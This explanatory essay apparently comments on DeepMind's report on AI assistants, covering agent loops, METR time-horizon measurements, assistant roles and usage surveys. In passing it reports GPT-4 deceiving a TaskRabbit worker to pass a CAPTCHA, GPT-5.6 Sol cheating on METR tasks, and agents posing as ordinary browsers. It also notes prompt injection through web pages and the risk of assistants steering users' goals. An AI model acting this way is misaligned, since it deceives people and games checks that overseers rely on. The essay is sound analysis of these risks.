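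The model now predicts the next tokens from this longer text, producing a call to search for a restaurant for two people from 7 o'clock. The search returns three restaurants. The model writes a call to book one of them, and the software may ask the user to approve the call before sending it. Once the restaurant's confirmation is in the input, the model writes an ordinary message to the user and the loop ends.

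A mistake at any step can spoil the rest, because later steps build on the same text. The model might look up the wrong date, or read "request received" as a confirmed booking. If a task took 50 steps and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole task would succeed 61 per cent of the time. Real agents do better if they notice and repair their errors. A web page may also contain text written to look like an instruction, which the model then follows. Chapter 3 discusses jailbreaking, in which users talk a model out of its safety training, but not web pages that hijack an innocent user's assistant.

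Assistants still act through the same basic loop, but they can now use much more software. The chapter's examples are mostly tools that developers connect one by one, such as calculators, search engines and databases, along with a few robots. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer by using screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard commands. An assistant like this can use a restaurant's website even if the restaurant offers no way for software to connect to its systems directly. It is also harder to limit, because a browser gives access to far more than one booking form.

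In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for describing tools to models and passing calls and results between them. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. Connecting ten assistants to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors without a standard, but only 110 implementations with one, because each assistant and each tool needs to support the protocol only once. The standard does not ensure that a tool is safe or that a model uses it sensibly.

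### Planning and the length of tasks

Chapter 3 says that language models could plan to some extent but not "with full competency". As evidence, it cites a test of an early version of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It worked out that it could use a CAPTCHA-solving service, but could not sign up for one without solving a CAPTCHA. With hints from the researchers, it deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving one.

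The team behind that test later became METR, which now publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon". METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

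p(t) = σ(a − b log₂ t).

The horizon is the t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

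METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. The chapter's claim that models need human hints to carry out a plan no longer holds for well-specified software tasks.

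The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated most of the human times in the new set instead of measuring them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

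Models exploit automatic checks as well as reward models. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The first figure is the most relevant to a user, since an assistant that fakes a result has not done the job.

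Performance is also weaker on work that software cannot score. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

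In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that we can infer little about real work from METR's horizons. He calculates horizons at an 80 per cent success rate from data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. Faisal reports his results, after an adjustment, as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer for the same models. Those estimates were converted from another index of AI ability, so the ratios are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas employees' requests often depend on things that only a colleague would know.

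The minutes understate the agents' ability, because 80 per cent is a demanding standard. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but people still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

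An assistant's user is usually in the same position as these employees, with a vaguely worded task and no automatic check of the result. This supports another of the chapter's claims, that fixed benchmarks do not always resemble real use and that researchers should also study how people interact with assistants. METR's tests improve greatly on lists of questions and answers because the agent has to act over many steps, but they still leave out the user.

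### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Hendricks and Rieser worry that an ability such as planning might emerge too quickly for developers to make it safe. They cite Jason Wei and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that some abilities are almost absent in small language models and improve sharply beyond a certain size. They also cite a 2023 reply by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

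Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The ability seems to appear from almost nothing in the right-hand column, but the left-hand column shows steady progress that started much earlier. In Wei and colleagues' favour, the right-hand column is often the one that matters in practice, because a phone number with one wrong digit won't reach the right restaurant. Researchers can use the smoother measure to anticipate the jump, but only if they are already tracking it.

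METR's figures suggest that planning on software tasks has improved quickly but fairly steadily, although they plot progress by release date, not model size. Measuring progress by task length can create apparent jumps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore take a model from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires a much larger improvement.

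## The four roles and the assistant as main interface

A model that can plan and use tools could help with almost anything people do on a computer. In Chapter 4, Gabriel and colleagues try to define more precisely what an assistant would do, starting with the products that companies were already selling in early 2024.

### Products and features

The chapter divides products that run on foundation models into four classes. Dialogue agents, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, converse with the user, for example to tutor, debug code or give advice. Specialist tools do one kind of work, such as programming (GitHub Copilot) or writing (Jasper). Application programming interfaces (APIs), from companies such as OpenAI and Cohere, let developers use a model inside their own software. AI assistants plan and carry out actions for a user. The early examples are Meta AI and Inflection AI's Pi.

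These classes overlap. Jasper's makers built it with OpenAI's API, so a product in the second class can be built on one in the third. The report also moves products between classes. Chapter 1 lists Gemini and even OpenAI's Assistants API among the earliest advanced assistants, and Chapter 3 adds ChatGPT.

Pi is a poor example of an assistant. According to Chapter 4, it offers relationship advice, brainstorming and career planning, all of which it can do by talking. Meta AI could at least search the web through Bing, but one search is a very short sequence of actions. Gabriel and colleagues admit that early assistants work "much like dialogue agents" and expect later ones to act more. But a functional definition depends on what a system is for, and if Inflection intended the 2023 version of Pi only to talk, its plans for later versions don't change that version's purpose.

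The features described in the chapter are also mostly predictions. Assistants would take in speech, the contents of the user's screen, and gestures seen through a camera. They would produce images and sound as well as text, and act both on the user's device and through other services. They would remember past conversations and infer what the user wants, so an assistant might stop scheduling morning meetings for someone who sleeps badly. Such inference and asking the user questions are both core features in the chapter. Memory and inference allow personalisation, but they can also prolong a mistake. For example, someone who once looked for a vegan restaurant for a friend's birthday could get vegan suggestions for months.

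### From thought to action

Three of the four assistant roles correspond to the steps a person takes in pursuing a goal: learning about the subject, developing ideas or drafts, and making and carrying out a plan. The fourth role extends the last step from single tasks to long-term goals. Gabriel and colleagues consider only one user with personal goals, not companies or governments, although they expect many uses by these organizations too.

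DeepMind's main example is a scientist. A *thought assistant* summarises the papers in her field, with text and graphics suited to what she already knows, and answers her questions. A *creative assistant* then proposes hypotheses about the open questions in that literature and designs follow-up experiments within her budget. It can also draft a blog post for the public and revise it with her. Finally, a *personal assistant* compares her calendar with the laboratory's booking system and reserves a morning, because she likes to read papers in the afternoon. It emails possible collaborators, adds those who accept to the booking, and pays.

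The report illustrates the fourth role, a *personal AI to further life goals*, with a runner who wants to get better at long distances. The assistant suggests routes, takes the goal into account when the runner asks about food, and offers encouragement at the right moment. Elsewhere the report uses looser names for the first two roles, "thought partner" and "creative partners".

| Role | Access it needs | What the user has to trust |
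|---|---|---|
| Thought assistant | Sources, and some idea of what the user knows | The summary is accurate and omits nothing important |
| Creative assistant | The user's notes, data and constraints | The ideas are sound |
| Personal assistant | Calendar, email, bookings and payments | It will use the user's name and money as expected |
| Personal AI for life goals | Much of the user's digital and physical life, probably through constant observation | It works only for the user's goals |

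The report gives trust its own chapter, but Chapter 4 raises it only for the fourth role, where it says users would need "full confidence" that the assistant has no conflict of interest. The other entries in the table follow from the scientist's example. She can check a summary against the papers and see afterwards whether the laboratory is booked. The runner has a harder problem because, even if the assistant recommends good shoes, the runner can't tell whether the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

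### Answers and drafts without an agent

The first two roles don't always need an agent. A model needs no tools to summarise a paper that the scientist pastes into a chat window. The chapter's examples of creative assistance include converting a table into JSON, a standard format for structured data. That is a job for something like a compiler, which is not an assistant according to Chapter 2.

To survey a whole field, by contrast, the system has to choose search terms, follow references from one paper to another, and decide when it has read enough. Chapter 2 counts gathering information as action, so a thought assistant that works this way is an agent, as is a creative assistant that looks up equipment prices to keep an experiment within budget.

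The first two roles therefore describe what the user gets, and either a dialogue agent or an assistant could provide it. The risks differ, because a chatbot without tools can give the scientist a false summary but can't send it to her collaborators.

### Help the user did not ask for

According to a rule in Chapter 5, on value alignment, an assistant is aligned with its user when it provides a benefit the user has asked for, in the way the user expects. Gabriel and colleagues want to protect people's control over their own lives, which they think a well-meaning assistant could weaken if people came to depend on it. The fourth role seems to break this rule, because the runner's assistant offers advice before anyone asks.

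A standing request solves part of the problem. If the runner asks in January for help finishing a marathon in under four hours, including reminders about food, that request covers a suggestion about pasta in March. In the chapter's example, though, the assistant is only "aware" of the runner's goal. If it inferred the goal by tracking morning runs, the runner hasn't asked for help, and the assistant should check before it starts coaching.

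Even a real request doesn't apply to everything. If the runner wants a recipe for a child's birthday cake and the assistant provides one with half the sugar without saying so, it has put marathon training ahead of the party. It could offer the ordinary recipe and mention the one with less sugar.

Google's Gemini Spark, a personal agent announced in May 2026, shows how broad a standing request can be. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google's new Gemini Spark is an always-on AI agent* (2026), it learns its user's daily routines and works in the background. Gizmodo (2026) quotes Google as saying that users choose to turn Spark on and that the company designed it to check with them before "major actions". Users who turn it on are in a sense making a request, but they specify very little about which benefits they want.

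The rule gives even less protection when an assistant influences the user's goals. The report's executive summary suggests that people may consult assistants when "choosing life goals", and Chapter 5 warns that powerful AI may have an incentive to change users' goals to easier ones. An assistant whose developer rewards it when users achieve their goals might persuade the runner to give up the marathon for a 10-kilometre race. The runner would then ask for help with the shorter race and get it as expected, so the assistant would satisfy the rule despite having manipulated its user.

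### The roles and the products of 2025

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, a product had to do most of a task independently, make at least three tool calls without help, and be able to change things on a computer "rather than merely conversing with users". It also had to handle loosely specified tasks of various kinds. The index therefore excluded agents that only write code or analyse legal documents, whereas the DeepMind definition allows an assistant to work in a single domain. The other criteria were the product's popularity or its developer's importance, and whether ordinary customers could use it without programming.

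Neither Pi nor Meta AI appears in the AI Agent Index. Meta is easily large enough to meet the test of importance, so Meta AI is probably absent because it did too little on its users' behalf. However, the list may omit some products that qualify, according to the index's *Further Details*.

| Type | Products | Examples | Usual autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with tools | 12 | Claude, Gemini | 1–3 |
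| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | 4–5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Agents, HubSpot Breeze | 1–2 during set-up, 3–5 in use |

The levels describe the user's part in the work and differ from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale. At level 1 the user directs the agent and makes the decisions, and at level 5 the user only watches.

The largest group of products serves organisations, a setting that Chapter 4 leaves out. The products' advertised uses only partly match the typology. Companies advertise twelve products for research and summarising, which is the thought assistant's job. They advertise seven mainly for operating websites to fill in forms, order goods or make bookings, as a personal assistant would, and another 11 for automating business work such as sales and support. Neither creative work nor life goals is among these main themes. The selection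 criteria partly explain why creative work is missing, because a program that only drafts text would not qualify, but a proactive life coach with access to email and payments would easily meet them. Companies had apparently built few such coaches by the end of 2025.

Products also combine roles in a way the typology doesn't show. ChatGPT Agent can answer a question at level 1 and act on websites at level 4 in the same chat window. Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not realise when a request will have consequences outside the chat. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying, but once Perplexity's Comet browser has its instructions, the user can't easily step in until it finishes. If the scientist's assistant worked like Comet, she might not find out which collaborators it had invited until after the emails had been sent.

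### Writing in the user's name

Chapter 4 leaves open whether the assistant writing those emails should tell the collaborators that it is an AI, or whether "minimal forms of impersonation" are acceptable. If the scientist reads and approves each email, it is hers, much like a letter typed by a secretary. But if the assistant conducts the whole exchange from her account, a colleague who thinks he is writing to her may confide something he would not have told an AI.

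Most developers had not publicly answered this question by the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default, to users or third parties, for 21 of the 30 agents. They summarise this as most agents not disclosing that they are AI, which is a little too strong because they relied on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. Some of the 21 may disclose it in practice. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent.

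Agents can also conceal themselves from websites. Six of the 30 identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable details that let a site recognise them. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they come from. The signature helps the website's operator, but a person who receives an email from the agent never sees it. The European Commission's disclosure guidelines address the chapter's question more directly, because they cover the people an agent contacts.

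### One assistant in place of many apps

Gabriel and colleagues predict that a single assistant could become the main way people use digital services. It would work on all of a user's devices, have full access to the user's private data, and interact with other services, people and assistants. It might show repair instructions through smart glasses or teach through a humanoid avatar. The more an assistant knows about different parts of someone's life, the more useful it can be in each of them, so developers have a reason to connect it to as many services as possible.

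The forecast covers both finding information and acting for the user. A person who wants to learn string theory now looks for pages other people have written. An assistant could instead write an explanation for that person's level and summarise the morning's news in the same way. It could also book flights and order groceries through APIs, so its user would rarely open an airline's website or a supermarket's app.

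This depends on the airline and the supermarket giving the assistant access to their services. The chapter mentions the need for suitable APIs but says little about why a company might refuse to provide them. A shop that sells advertising on its pages loses some of that revenue when software does the shopping. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet does not identify itself as an agent. The dispute over identification matters so much partly because browser agents can work without an API. Two-thirds of the agents in the index also support the Model Context Protocol, the shared standard for connecting models to tools, which makes other services easier to reach.

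Companies have since released much of what the forecast describes. Google's Spark keeps working when its user's laptop is closed and connects to Gmail, Docs and Sheets without set-up, according to the company's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). Bell's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (2026) reported in September that Meta's agent Muse can shop, send emails and plan trips. In November Google began adding a "Task mode" to Gemini, which Newsroom America says can phone businesses, analyse utility bills and make purchases within a spending cap. The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's Dots and an assistant from the start-up Instinct, and suggests that the era of personal agents may finally have arrived.

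Siegler (2026), in *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, points to earlier promises of this kind in Apple's "Knowledge Navigator" concept video and Microsoft's Bob, Clippy and Cortana. He argues that such products work for a demonstration or two and then break. Those failures are weak evidence against software that can now complete a working week of well-specified programming. But Li and colleagues' test with simulated users showed that agents still struggle with the everyday tasks of a personal assistant.

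There is less sign of a single assistant taking over. Fortune (2026) contrasted Meta's focus on the home with the office-work agents of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Spark works easily with Gmail because Google owns both, and other companies have the same reason to favour their own services. People could end up with several assistants, much as they now have several apps.

The market may still be concentrated at the level of the underlying models. Almost all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The main exceptions are products from Chinese developers with their own models. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety at one supplier could affect many products at once. A user who switches assistants to escape a fault might find that the new one uses the same model.

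### What people use assistants for

Evidence from ChatGPT suggests that people mostly want the first two roles. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) reported that three-quarters of consumer conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. The study also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), 49 per cent were "Asking", 40 per cent "Doing" and 11 per cent "Expressing". "Doing", which made up 56 per cent of use at work, includes writing text, code or a table, which the typology assigns to the creative assistant rather than the personal assistant.

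These figures are weak evidence about demand for the other roles, because people can't delegate a task to a product that can't do it. They are also based on message counts, so a request that saves a day's work counts the same as a question about spelling.

Newer studies show that conversation for its own sake is growing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that delegation of tasks did not grow. "Expressing", which includes social and emotional talk, rose to about a fifth of conversations in each country. The share also rose among existing users, so newcomers with different habits can't fully explain the increase. The balance varies between groups of users. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression accounted for 17 per cent of conversations and practical guidance for 15 per cent, about half its share in OpenAI's global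 figures.

Companionship is not one of the four roles, although Gabriel and colleagues mention it several times and discuss it in later chapters. The typology starts from a person pursuing a goal in steps, and someone who chats to an AI out of boredom may have no further goal. A companion also doesn't need to plan or act on anyone's behalf, so many companion apps would not be assistants under Chapter 2's definition.

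Many young people nevertheless use AI this way. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 per cent had asked it for advice, and 82 per cent had used it to look things up. The figure for advice suggests an interest in the kind of help a life-goals assistant would give, but these people had asked for advice and may not want an assistant that volunteers it. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or using AI made them lonelier.
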